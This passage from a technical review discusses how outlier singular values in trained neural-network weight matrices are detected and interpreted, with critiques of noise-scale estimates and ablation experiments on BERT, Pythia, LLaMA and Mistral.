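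Batch size can affect the spectrum just as much. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) trained MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, with different batch sizes until the training loss was below 0.01. The spectrum of its fully connected layer ranged from a Marchenko–Pastur bulk, through a bulk with separate outliers, to a heavy tail. Networks that fit their training data about equally well can therefore have very different spectra. Changing the batch size probably also changed the number of steps needed to reach that loss, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of noisier gradients from that of more updates.

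Hodgkinson and colleagues fit these spectra with a family of curves whose main parameter sets how strongly neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other. When the parameter is infinite, the curve is the Marchenko–Pastur law. The three heaviest spectra needed values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. In their theory, weak repulsion reflects rigid structure in the network's features. The fits are good, but a flexible curve can fit a spectrum well without being evidence of what produced it.

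### How to test for an outlier

The best reference for a trained layer's spectrum is the layer's own initial matrix, if a checkpoint from before training exists. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* plots the quantiles of the trained spectrum against those of the initial one, so an unchanged spectrum gives a diagonal line. This comparison works for any initialisation, including orthogonal matrices, for which the Marchenko–Pastur edge would be the wrong benchmark. But it can miss changes in the singular vectors, because an update can rotate or reflect directions without changing any singular value.

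Without the initial matrix, we have to estimate the noise scale from the trained weights. The standard deviation of the entries overestimates it because it includes the outliers' contribution. If outliers account for half of the sum of squared entries, the estimated upper edge of the bulk is too high by a factor of √2, which hides the weaker outliers. In a rectangular layer, the estimated lower edge is also too high, so ordinary small singular values appear to fall below the bulk.

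The median singular value is safer when there are only a few outliers, because they barely affect it. In a square Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/d, the median is 0.81, so dividing the observed median by 0.81 gives the scale. If training has changed much of the spectrum, no single number will recover the original noise.

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) use the median differently, estimating the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 plus the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For square noise matrices, this gives only a third of the true variance. With the standard edge formula, 31 per cent of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would then count as outliers. Dewage and colleagues report between 33 and 39 per cent in the square attention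 matrices of eleven transformers, so most of these "outliers" may be ordinary bulk values.

The error also distorts comparisons between layers. Dewage and colleagues find far fewer outliers in value matrices when several attention heads share them, as in LLaMA-3. One side of these matrices is four times as long as the other, and for that shape the same rule would count 13 per cent of pure noise as outliers. They report 21 per cent. For LLaMA-2's square value matrices, the rule would count 31 per cent of pure noise as outliers, and they report 34 per cent. LLaMA-3 therefore has the larger excess over random matrices, at 8 percentage points compared with 3.

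A singular value just above the edge of the bulk may still be a finite-size fluctuation. One check is to shuffle the entries of the trained matrix many times and compare that singular value with the largest one from each shuffle. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Testing hundreds of matrices this way requires a stricter cutoff, because some will exceed an ordinary one by chance.

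### Which directions matter in transformers

Passing such a test shows that a direction isn't noise, but not that the network uses it. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for further evidence in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. They measured whether a layer's input singular vectors line up with the directions in which its inputs vary, and how much worse the model became when they removed singular values.

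The first test measured each singular vector's largest cosine with any eigenvector of the inputs' covariance matrix. Random vectors would give about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4096. In one of BERT's up-projection matrices, which expand the signal inside each block, singular vectors outside the bulk had cosines above 0.5, while those inside had much lower ones. The query matrix in Llama's tenth block also had a few large outliers that clearly aligned with the covariance eigenvectors.

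The attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, mostly stayed within the bulk and showed little alignment. This is some evidence against the idea that the number of outputs alone determines the shape of the spectrum, because all the matrices in one model share the same output vocabulary, yet some deviate strongly from the random curve and others hardly do.

Pythia's public checkpoints show no alignment at the start of training. After 1,000 updates, the directions with large singular values had begun to align in every type of matrix in the tenth block. The attention-output matrix later lost this alignment, so a direction that stands out early may not last.

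Staats and colleagues then split the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth hurt predictions for every type of matrix. For the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than removing a group from the middle. A cutoff that keeps only large singular values would discard the directions in this smallest tenth first.

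Learning can produce an unusually small singular value when an update opposes the existing weights. In a layer with four times as many neurons as inputs, the bulk runs from 1 to 3, and an opposed spike of strength 1 lowers one singular value to about 0.82. An independent spike in Gaussian noise can't do this, because it only lengthens the vectors it acts on. Staats and colleagues set the noise scale from the variance of each trained matrix, so some of their small outliers could result from placing the bulk's lower edge too high, but the removal experiment doesn't depend on where that edge lies.

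They also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but removing the smallest tenth afterwards lowered it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on these directions. A simpler possibility is that the network can learn to work around missing directions during fine-tuning, but has no chance to do so when they are removed afterwards.

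Dewage and colleagues also removed singular values, and the results are more informative than their outlier counts. In Mistral-7B, removing everything above their threshold, about a third of all singular values in the attention matrices, lowered accuracy on three benchmarks nearly to chance. In LLaMA-2, removing an equally large number from below the threshold lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and by 13 points on the knowledge test MMLU. The comparison is only rough because the models differ and because the large singular values hold most of the squared weight.

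LLaMA-3's value matrices were an exception, because the model needed directions below the threshold. When Dewage and colleagues removed about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each layer, chosen at random from those below the threshold, accuracy on MMLU fell from 66 to 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

A drop in accuracy after removing singular values doesn't prove that training put information in them. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. They then removed singular values from those two layers until the remaining ones summed to a fifth of the original total. The normal network kept an accuracy of about 50 per cent, while the frozen one fell to chance. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had been trained to rely on their random outputs.
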